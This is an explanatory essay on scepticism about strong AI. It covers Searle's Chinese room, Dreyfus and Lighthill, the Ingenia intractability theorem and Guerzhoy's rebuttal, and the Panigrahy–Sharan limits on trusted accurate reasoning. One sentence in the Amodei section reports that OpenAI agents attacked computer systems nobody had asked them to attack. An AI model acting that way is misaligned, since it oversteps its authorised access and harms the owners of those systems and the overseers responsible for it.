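# Scepticism about strong AI and the possible harm of pursuing it to science and society

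## What strong AI means and what its sceptics claim

Strong AI is machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human cognition in general, not only at one task such as chess or translation. Several companies have made building it their stated goal. Sceptics make two claims. The infeasibility claim is that nobody can build strong AI in the foreseeable future, and the harm claim is that trying to build it damages science and society.

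Either claim can be true without the other. A project that fails can still do harm by using up money, electricity and talent, or by leaving people with false beliefs about what it produced. A project can also do harm because it succeeds. Someone who thinks the goal is out of reach may still think the attempt is worthwhile for what researchers find along the way.

The harm claim is about the pursuit of strong AI, meaning the research, investment and policy directed at building it, not everyday use of AI tools. If a student learns less because a chatbot writes their essays, that harm comes from using the chatbot, and it would be just as large if the chatbot's maker had never tried to build strong AI.

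### Minds and performance

The philosopher John Searle gave "strong AI" its original, narrower sense in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). He used it for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and that its program explains how human thinking works. Weak AI, by contrast, is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle rejected strong AI with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols, and produces answers that nobody outside can tell from a native speaker's. Searle argued that the person still doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer could likewise perform perfectly by following a program without understanding anything.

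Most of the present dispute is about performance. The usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Definitions differ on which tasks count and how high the bar is. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* (2026). Researchers at the same laboratory proposed a graded scale in 2023, on which a "competent" AGI need only outperform half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) treat generality as the mark of human-level intelligence. A person can play chess, work out why the opponent left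 the room angry, and later use the episode in a novel. Two people who disagree about whether AGI is close may have different thresholds in mind.

A person can accept AGI and deny strong AI in Searle's sense. On Searle's argument, a computer might do every cognitive task as well as people do and still understand nothing. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, notes that AGI may count as a form of weak AI, though one close to strong AI because generality is so characteristic of human intelligence. Conversely, someone might believe that a machine could have a simple mind, perhaps comparable to a mouse's, but doubt that engineers will match human abilities this century. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. He held that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could also think, but that running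 a program is not enough.

Many of the feared harms and hoped-for benefits of AI don't depend on whether it has a mind. A system that understands nothing could still take over someone's job, break into a computer network or discover a drug. The question matters more in cognitive science, where some researchers treat AI systems as working examples of a mind.

### Possible in principle and feasible in practice

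Something is possible in principle if no law of logic or nature rules it out, whatever time and resources it would take. It is feasible in practice if people could achieve it with the time, data and computing power they could realistically have. A table that lists a sensible reply to every possible 100-word opening of a conversation is logically possible, for example, but nobody will ever build it. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, it would need 1,000^100, or 10^300, entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

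Computer scientists call a problem intractable when every method for solving it needs resources that grow out of reach as the problem gets larger. People hold conversations without any such table, so the fact that the table is hopeless does not make conversation intractable in this sense. Showing that a problem is intractable requires ruling out all the cleverer methods as well.

Sceptics who sound alike can make different claims. Van Rooij and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that human cognition is a form of computation, which means that some program behaves as people do, namely the one people are running. They deny that anyone can find such a program by training a machine on human behaviour, and they offer a mathematical proof that the task is intractable. Their prediction covers the next few decades or so. Fjelland makes the stronger claim that AGI is impossible in principle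 for computers, because computers do not grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world. Cheaper computing power would answer an objection about expense but not Fjelland's objection, and it would help little against an intractability proof, if the proof is sound.

A second distinction is between human-like systems, which behave as people do, mistakes included, and human-level systems, which perform as well as people, perhaps by quite different means. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was better than human at chess but not very human-like. It searched through huge numbers of positions, whereas human players, as Fjelland points out, mix calculation with intuition.

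Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to both kinds of system. Their formal model, however, scores a program by whether people might behave the same way in the same situation, so a chess move too good for any person to find would count as an error. The model fits the aim of copying human cognition better than the aim of matching human results, and an argument against human-level AI needs a further step to connect the two.

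### Early sceptics

Doubts about strong AI are nearly as old as the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that within a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute and a centre of early AI work, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant. The next year he delivered a critical report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The leaders of RAND's AI project called it nonsense and did not want it published. According to Fjelland, it became the most requested report in RAND's history after its release. Dreyfus expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which argued that much human knowledge is tacit, so nobody can state it explicitly for a computer.

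While Dreyfus asked what computers could ever do, the mathematician James Lighthill assessed what British AI research had delivered so far. He wrote his 1973 report for the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic science. According to the linguist Bender (2026), the report contrasted great enthusiasm with lacklustre results, and significant cuts to British AI funding followed. American funding had shrunk in the same way after the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation. The usual explanation for these lean periods, as Bender relates it, is that researchers promised more than their technology could do and funders lost faith.

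The episode shows that scepticism can redirect a whole field's funding. It is weak evidence about whether the field's goal is feasible, because research can disappoint its funders for decades even when what it seeks is achievable. Machine translation disappointed the American government in 1966, and millions of people now use it daily.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), raised a different kind of objection. He had written Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' typed remarks into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished fast calculation from human reason, which in Fjelland's summary includes prudence, the ability to decide rightly in a concrete situation, and wisdom, the ability to see the whole. Weizenbaum held that computers could not replace these abilities and, separately,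 that they should not. He thought it wrong to give computers work that calls for respect and understanding between people, such as psychotherapy, however well they performed it.

That moral objection holds however far technology advances, so it is the clearest early example of a harm argument that does not depend on strong AI being infeasible. It is narrower than the modern harm claim, because Weizenbaum objected to certain uses of computers, and someone could oppose those uses and still favour research towards strong AI.

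### Machine learning and large language models

The programs that Dreyfus first criticised followed rules written by people. Today's leading systems are built by machine learning, which fits a program to examples or feedback instead. The program is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. An engineer can build a program that recognises cats by supplying labelled pictures, without having to define a cat. Because the network learns distinctions that people cannot put into words, many people came to see Dreyfus's point about tacit knowledge as obsolete, although Fjelland argues that it still holds outside well-defined domains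 such as board games.

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position *t*, the model assigns a probability *p* to every token that might come next, given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of

−log *p*(token *t* | tokens 1 to *t* − 1),

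a quantity that is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers then train the model further on feedback, for example people's ratings of its answers or automatic checks of whether a piece of code runs. They also connect it to tools such as web browsers and let it work through many steps towards a goal, in which case they call the system an agent.

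The case for reaching AGI this way rests partly on the abundance of human data. Van Rooij and Guest, in a preprint of *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe the underlying intuition as being that AI systems will converge on human behaviour if given enough of this data. That description fits training to predict human text, but it fits training on feedback less well, because feedback can reward a correct proof or a working program whether or not a person would have produced it.

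### Four positions in the present dispute

Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, both of Radboud University in the Netherlands, hold that strong AI is infeasible and that pursuing it is harmful. They call the systems that developers can build "decoys", meaning AI systems that seem to work like a human mind but do not. Van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, and that the attempt pollutes the planet and exploits badly paid workers. They also warn that psychologists who treat decoys as minds, or as theories of the mind, will do bad science. Despite the progress of recent years, van Rooij still says in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* (2026) that even astronomical resources would not bring companies close to human-level cognition.

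The harms on their list depend on infeasibility to different degrees. A decoy misleads scientists only if it fails to work like a mind, so that harm depends on the first claim. Pollution and poor pay would be harms even if the project succeeded, though supporters could then weigh large benefits against them. The sceptics also worry that researchers who let AI do their theorising will lose skill, a harm that comes from using AI tools. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) argues that the intractability proof has a specific flaw and that its result remains unproved.

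Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, whose research helped create modern neural networks, thinks strong AI is feasible and its pursuit dangerous. In November 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he described very rapid progress towards intelligent machines and said that people who still doubt it are in denial. He called for an urgent stop to the advance towards ever more capable systems that their makers may not be able to control. His reasoning, that the danger grows with the machines' abilities, is close to the reverse of van Rooij and Guest's. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years, until the release of ChatGPT in 2022 showed how far the field had come. He objects to the way companies now pursue strong AI. LawZero, the non-profit he founded,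 is itself trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told CBS News that a much better world could result if people deal with the risks.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis consider strong AI both feasible and, if handled well, hugely beneficial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeats the prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also argues that the industry must slow down, because AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI and because, earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes a slower pace, with outside evaluators working inside the companies, but not a halt to training.

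Amodei's view is closer to Bengio's than the labels "beneficial" and "dangerous" suggest, but they disagree about whether a careful company should keep building strong AI. Amodei argues that stopping would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Bengio rejects the argument that the race with China justifies building it, as well as each company's belief that it alone would act responsibly. He holds that no company is ready to build such systems safely, and that neither the United States nor China is ready either.

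Hassabis has quickly shortened his forecast for AGI. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, and by October 2026 two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April 2026 he still listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems. He told Mint's interviewer that winning the race means bringing AGI into the world safely and for everyone's benefit. According to Tom's Guide, he has also acknowledged choosing some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. Amodei and Hassabis know the unreleased technology better than most outsiders, but both have a stake in its success.

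Yann LeCun holds a fourth view, that present methods are inadequate but the goal is worth pursuing. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. From 2022 onwards he argued that models trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence, because text conveys too little about how the physical world behaves. He proposed systems that learn a "world model", which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change, and he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company around that idea. Daou (2026) described a discussion with LeCun and Bengio in *Safety vs Innovation?*, written that February, and found their divergence more striking than their agreement.

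LeCun's doubts are sometimes quoted in support of the infeasibility claim, but they are much weaker. Van Rooij and Guest mean their conclusion to cover every machine-learning method, including those not yet invented, whereas LeCun expects a better method to work. LeCun's position is also easier to challenge with ordinary evidence. Each new ability that language models acquire, such as proving mathematical conjectures, narrows the range of things that text-trained systems supposedly cannot do, while an argument about all possible learning methods depends on whether its mathematics is correct.

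## A mathematical argument that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that building a human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who attempts the task. Sceptics often point instead to what present AI systems get wrong, and a better system could prove them mistaken.

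### Dr. Ingenia's task

The argument gives Ingenia far better conditions than any real company has. She can keep drawing examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her examples contain no errors, irrelevant detail or sampling bias. Companies, by contrast, take much of their training data from the internet, where nobody records exactly what prompted a given sentence. She may use any present or future method to turn the examples into a program. She also knows that a suitable program exists, because the argument treats human thinking as computation.

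She needs only a modest chance of producing a program that matches human behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The argument is that if even this task is intractable, the real task, with messy data and a higher standard of success, must be at least as hard.

To prove anything about the task, they turn it into a precise problem called AI-by-Learning, which uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
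|---|---|
| *s*, *b* | A situation and a behaviour, each written as a string of 0s and 1s |
| *n* | The length of the strings that describe situations, which measures how complex the situations are |
| *D* | The probability distribution from which Ingenia draws her pairs of situations and behaviours (*D*ₙ for situations of length *n*) |
| *B* | The set of all possible behaviours |
| *B*ₛ | The behaviours that people might show in situation *s* |
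| *A* | The algorithm that Ingenia ends up with; *A*(*s*) is what it does in situation *s* |
| *L*_A | The program that describes *A* |
| *K* | The greatest length the program may have, which depends on the available memory |
| δ(*n*) | The smallest acceptable probability of finding a good enough algorithm |
| ε(*n*) | The margin by which the algorithm must beat chance |

Ingenia receives *K* and a way of sampling from *D*. She must find a program *L*_A, no longer than *K*, whose algorithm *A* satisfies the following condition with probability at least δ(*n*):

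Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left-hand side is the probability that, in a randomly drawn situation, the algorithm does something a person might do. On the right, |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the success rate of random guessing. For example, if people might show two of eight possible behaviours, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and the algorithm must succeed more than a quarter of the time, by a margin of ε(*n*).

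Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) can be small, but they must be "non-negligible", which means that for large *n* they stay above 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d*. For example, 1/*n*² is non-negligible but 1/2^*n* is not. At *n* = 100, the first is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in 10^30.

The argument assumes a programming language that can describe at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or something equivalent, on the grounds that a cruder one could not capture human thinking. The result holds even if every candidate program runs quickly, so the claimed difficulty lies in finding the right program.

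### Easy rules and hidden rules

A short, fast program can still be almost impossible to find from examples of what it does. Suppose a learner sees strings of 200 random bits, each with a one-bit answer, and has to work out the rule that produces the answers. If the rule is "copy the third bit", the learner finds it quickly. There are 200 rules of the form "copy bit number *i*", and each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones, so after 20 examples the third bit is almost certainly the only candidate left.

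Now suppose the rule is "encrypt the string with a secret key and give the first bit of the result". This rule also has a short program, made up of a standard encryption routine and the key. A learner who knows the routine but not the key can try every key. A 20-bit key takes up to 2^20 tries, or about a million, which a laptop can manage. A 128-bit key takes up to 2^128 tries, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, which is hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

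More examples would not help much. About 150 already contain enough information to identify a 128-bit key, since each one rules out half of the remaining wrong keys. The learner still needs a quick way to find the right key, and nobody knows one for a good cipher.

Whether a quick way could exist is related to a famous open question in computer science, known as P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly, as with a completed sudoku. If the two classes were the same, some algorithm could break state-of-the-art encryption (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

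A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring territories match. A method that worked for every map could also answer a question about routes through subway networks, because the networks can be translated into maps. Such a translation is called a reduction, and the Ingenia theorem depends on one.

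### From Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning

The theorem starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw examples from a distribution of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The solver also receives a length limit *k* and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some fast program no longer than *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time.
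- **Chance:** no program of that length, even a slow one, predicts *y* with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to determine which case holds. In the chance case, the programs' advantage over coin-tossing is tiny. With *n* = 10,000 and γ = 1/2, for example, it is at most 1/2^100.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart even though they are so different, as the secret-key rule shows. A short program predicts all of the rule's answers, but to anyone without the key they look like real coin tosses, which no short program would predict. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. His proof covers every possible method, not only trying keys.

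Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose, in order to derive a contradiction, that somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They use it to build a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a "situation" and each *y* as a "behaviour", and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the supposed learning method many times on examples from the distribution, and keep the program from each run.
3. Test every program on new examples and pick the most accurate one.
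4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it does not.

In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run has at least a δ(*n*) probability of finding one that beats chance by ε(*n*). Many runs can make up for a low success rate. If each run has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. In the chance case, no program within the length limit can beat guessing by a noticeable margin, so no run can find one. The solver is therefore fast and nearly always right. Hirahara proved that no such solver exists, so the fast method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist either.

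Like most intractability results, this one rests on unproved assumptions. According to Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, arguments of this type rely on P and NP being different, and on the related assumption that algorithms that use random numbers cannot quickly solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe both, and the dispute over the theorem is mostly about other things.

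### The conclusion that existing systems are decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no company's system can have solved AI-by-Learning, because companies produce their systems either by fast methods or by cutting slow ones short. On this argument, the systems must go wrong in exponentially many situations, however human-like they appear, which is why van Rooij and colleagues call them decoys.

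They also apply the argument to parts of the mind, including language, reasoning and perception, because each can deal with an unlimited range of situations. They don't think engineers could build the parts separately and join them up either. If both steps were tractable, the whole task would be too, which contradicts the theorem.

Many people find today's systems convincingly human-like, but the authors reply that these people have not tested the systems critically enough. They expect more rigorous tests to reveal large differences between the systems and people, and they cite studies that did. These differences only weakly support the theorem, since most of its critics would expect them too. The reply also makes the theorem hard to test, because whenever a system passes a test, a defender can say the test was not rigorous enough.

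The low standard of success is another problem for the argument. Suppose a "behaviour" is a ten-word reply from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. There are 10^30 possible replies, and even if a trillion of them were sensible, a random one would be sensible only once in 10^18 attempts. A chatbot that replied sensibly one time in 100 would therefore do far better than chance. Today's chatbots reply sensibly much more often than that, so in ordinary conversation they appear to meet the standard that the theorem supposedly shows is out of reach.

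A defender can answer that intractability concerns what happens as situations grow longer, and that success with short ones proves little. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that the problem may be solvable when *n* is small. But real situations are finite, and the theorem alone does not show that they are too large for the problem to be solvable. The same difficulty came up in earlier attempts to apply complexity theory to the mind. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) raises the objection that the theory mainly studies how resource demands grow without limit, while human intelligence, like every real computing system, has a finite capacity.

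At a particular input size, an intractable method can need fewer steps than a tractable one. A method that takes 1.01^*n* steps counts as intractable but needs only about 21,000 steps at *n* = 1,000, while a method that takes *n*^10 steps counts as tractable but needs 10^30. Showing that human-like AI is out of reach for decades would therefore require an estimate of the number of steps needed at the scale of human life, as well as a proof that this number grows quickly.

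### Human behaviour or any behaviour whatever

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto identified a more basic problem. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem two years earlier.

He argues that the proof uses the letter *D* for two things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, *D* can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including one that has nothing to do with people. The proof needs this generality because the solver for Perfect-vs-Chance must work on whatever distribution it receives. But a learning method might work well on human behaviour and fail on the secret-key rule. Such a method could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence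 would not contradict Hirahara's result.

Guerzhoy points out that the theorem's appendix requires the learning method to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The reduction works with that requirement, but the theorem then shows only that no fast method can learn every rule that has a short, fast program. This is a much weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's abstract, and computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed rules are hard to learn. Without the requirement, *D* can mean human behaviour, as the paper claims, but the paper does not show how to translate Perfect-vs-Chance into the problem of learning that behaviour.

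The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels of ImageNet photographs" throughout and every step would work just as well. The result would be a proof that nobody can learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. The same substitution works for telling dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the brightness of the pixels. Guerzhoy uses the example to show that an argument about a particular task has to use some fact about that task, not to claim that image recognition in general is a solved problem.

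He compares the mistake to a familiar one about logic puzzles. In the problem called SAT, a solver must decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard, but many individual puzzles are easy. If every condition involves at most two variables, for instance, a fast method always works. To show that a particular puzzle is hard, one must therefore examine that puzzle. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, adds that people can exploit a regularity in a particular case, settle for an approximation or avoid having to solve the problem.

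The objection also undermines the idea that Ingenia's task is an easier version of the real one. Perfect data and a low standard of success make it easier, but having to learn any distribution at all makes it harder, possibly by much more. The difficulty of Ingenia's task therefore doesn't show that the real one is at least as hard.

The paper considers it important that *D* is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample it quickly. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has implied the same in a post on X. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes very little. It still allows distributions full of strings that break every rule of grammar, or in which each "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic function. Real human behaviour is highly structured. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes that people respond to have the regularities of natural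 images.

### Could a better proof succeed?

One way to repair the proof would be to find the hard cases in human behaviour. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption, so some of their behaviour is as unpredictable as the secret-key rule. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can.

Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough. People have limited working memory, so they write down their intermediate steps. If the training data include those steps, the procedure may become much easier to learn. If the data omit them, the problem may be hard merely because information is missing. No person or machine could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that appears nowhere in the data, so failing at this would not make a machine less human-like. Repairing the proof this way would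 require finding behaviour that people can learn from one another but that no machine could feasibly learn from examples.

A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that no method is better than all others on every possible problem, but a method can still do very well on one kind of problem if its bias suits the data. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, looked for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which helps because an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. A learner with an equivalent bias for the secret-key rule would have most of the key built in.

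No one has shown whether there is a suitable bias for human behaviour that engineers can find. Guerzhoy says explicitly that he has not proved human-like AI to be learnable. His objection leaves open the question that the theorem was supposed to settle.

Recent experience suggests that many useful tasks are closer to "copy the third bit" than to the secret-key rule. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances are delivering most of the benefits people once expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. These benefits would be hard to explain if learning were hopeless on every problem that lacks a general fast method. The pattern fits the view that real tasks contain regularities that learning methods can exploit, and that designers of good codes deliberately remove such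 regularities.

Van Rooij and colleagues also challenge the claim that AGI is inevitable, which is a more modest aim. They argue that anyone who calls success inevitable would need to prove that a fast procedure exists and that they have it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But most forecasts about technology claim only that something is likely, and people support them with trends and trials. An engineer in 1900 could have had good reasons to expect aeroplanes without a proof that they were inevitable.

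### How people came to have human minds

If making a human-like mind is intractable, the existence of human minds needs explaining. Guerzhoy raises this problem for anyone who believes that people are physical systems produced by physical processes. If such processes could not tractably produce creatures with human language, he argues, then either P = NP, and problems that look intractable are not, or human minds are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Our existence is consistent with such an accident, since only a planet where it happened would have anyone to notice. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in the accident.

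Sceptics can reasonably reply that evolution never had to solve AI-by-Learning, because it had no samples of human behaviour to match. Natural selection favoured traits that helped organisms survive and reproduce, and the human mind was one result. Ingenia has to match behaviour specified in advance, whereas evolution could have produced many different minds. The existence of people therefore does not show that her task is tractable.

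This answer makes it harder for the sceptics to argue that intelligence in general is difficult to build because human intelligence is difficult to imitate. If capable minds can arise from a process that does not aim to copy anyone, engineers might also produce one without copying people. The result might not be very human-like, but it could still be human-level. However, evolution needed billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so its success does not show that engineers could do the same soon.

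Children are a more difficult case for the theorem, because they learn to behave as people do within a few years, largely from examples. Evolution has already shaped a child's brain for the task, which gives the child a very strong inductive bias. At least one combination of bias and data therefore works for human behaviour. Whether engineers can find another depends on the specifics of brains, data and learning methods, so a proof about arbitrary distributions cannot settle the question.

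### Learning from trial and feedback

Ingenia's program succeeds when it does what a person might do, but much of machine learning has a different goal. *There's no I in AI* (2025), a talk given at the Dutch research institute CWI, illustrates the difference with a program that learns noughts and crosses. The program links every board position to the positions that can follow it and gives each link an initial weight of zero. It then learns by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. It needs the rules of the game and a way to tell who has won, but no examples of human play.

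AI-by-Learning does not describe this kind of training, because it counts an excellent move as an error if no person would have made it. A program can also learn to write mathematical proofs from feedback, since a computer can check each step without knowing how a mathematician would have written it. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any method, including trial and feedback, but she would still have to produce human-like behaviour. Their theorem therefore does not limit how well a program can perform when the goal is to win or to be right rather than to match people.

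Learning by trial and feedback can also be intractable. If a lock opens for only one of 2^128 combinations and gives no sign when a guess is close, no learner could open it by experiment. Most tasks that people care about provide more feedback. A game can go better or worse, a program can pass some of its tests, and a difficult proof often has easier parts. To extend the infeasibility claim to human-level AI, sceptics would have to show that learning important human abilities is more like guessing the lock's combination.

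For large language models, an argument about imitation applies most directly to the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict human text. Even at that stage, the model only has to learn enough for later training to build on, which does not require reproducing human behaviour in full.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A more recent theorem takes a different route and does not depend on how a system learns. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper revised in 2026, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define the properties strictly:

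- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer. It may reply "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people **trust** a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts methods that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used in the 1930s to find limits on mathematical proof and computation. Suppose that the system, *A*, checks whether computer programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they always finish. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program *G* that uses *A*'s verdicts. The input to *G* consists of a program *P* and a record of *A* examining *P*. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "well-behaved", *G* runs *P* on that same input and then gives a different output from *P*'s. Otherwise *G* stops.

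If *A* is accurate, *G* always finishes, because it runs *P* only when *A* has correctly declared *P* well-behaved. But *A* can never declare *G* itself well-behaved. If it did, someone could give *G* a genuine record of that verdict together with a copy of *G*, and *G* would then have to produce an output different from its own output, which is impossible. People who trust *A* can follow this argument and conclude that *G* always finishes, but *A* cannot reach that verdict. They have solved a problem that *A* can't solve, so by definition *A* lacks human-level reasoning.

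The result still holds if engineers train an improved system to recognise *G*, because the same method produces a new program on which the new system fails. It also holds for systems that give probabilities and need only be within 0.25 of the true value. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for every such system that always finishes, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, although the system always abstains on it.

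They also prove a version for finite problems, where the objection about unlimited growth does not apply. The problem is to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of size *T*. For some networks, a short proof shows that there is no route, but an accurate and trusted system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly *T* steps.

The people in the argument have no special insight into computation. They reach their conclusion by assuming that *A* is accurate. The system could also prove that if *A* is accurate, then *G* always finishes, but it cannot assert that *G* always finishes without becoming inaccurate. The authors distinguish their result from older arguments that Gödel's work shows that human minds are superior to every machine, and they note that people reason with limited resources and make mistakes.

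Their definition of human-level reasoning is also far more demanding than the usual definitions of AGI. It requires a system to solve every problem that any person can provably solve, which no individual human can do. AGI in the usual sense need not meet this standard and may sometimes be wrong, as people are. A system could outperform the best scientists in every field and still fail to judge a program built from a description of itself. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that strong AI is infeasible.

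The proof limits what people can expect of a perfectly reliable system. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to other questions about what programs do, including whether a program will ever enter a state defined as harmful. Suppose a company builds an AI system to answer that question, and the system always finishes running and never enters a harmful state itself. If it never makes a mistake and its users rely on that, there will be some program that the users can classify with a short proof but the system cannot classify.

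## Philosophical arguments that machines cannot match the mind

Philosophers have argued for more than 60 years that computers cannot match the human mind, but their claims differ. Searle argued that running a program is not enough for having a mind, even if the computer can do everything people do. Others, including Dreyfus, argued that computers would be unable to do some things people can do, so a capable enough machine would prove them wrong.

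### The Chinese room

Searle aimed his thought experiment at a program that answered questions about short stories, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale University. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate it answer no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the program understood the stories and explained how people understand them.

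In the Chinese room, Searle himself follows the rules. He receives the restaurant description, the story and the questions in Chinese, and he also answers questions about stories in English. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English ones. In 1984 he set out the wider argument in a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reproduces:

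1. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they handle symbols according to their form.
2. Human minds have semantics, meaning that their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

The thought experiment supports the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the notes and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise all of it and work outdoors, so that he contained the entire system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

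That answer assumes that if a process in Searle's head understands Chinese, Searle does too. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block compare the memorised program to a second person in the same head. If someone asks Searle in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the response will not describe his breakfast, because it comes from the program and its data. Any understanding the program produces would belong to a mind other than Searle's, so his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence that such understanding is absent. Similarly, a brain can understand English even though no single neuron does.

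Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply assume that the system understands. He was right that they haven't proved it. But he claimed to have shown that there is no understanding, and to show that, he has to rule it out everywhere in the system, not only in himself.

Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, but propose to give it cameras, arms and wheels so that it can learn about hamburgers as a child does. Searle thought this conceded his main point, since it makes understanding depend on more than symbols. He also imagined himself inside the robot, with some of the Chinese symbols coming from a camera and others moving the robot's legs. He argued that he would not know this and would still understand nothing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man passing symbols along may be the wrong kind of connection between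 a robot and the world, and that its failure doesn't show that every connection would fail.

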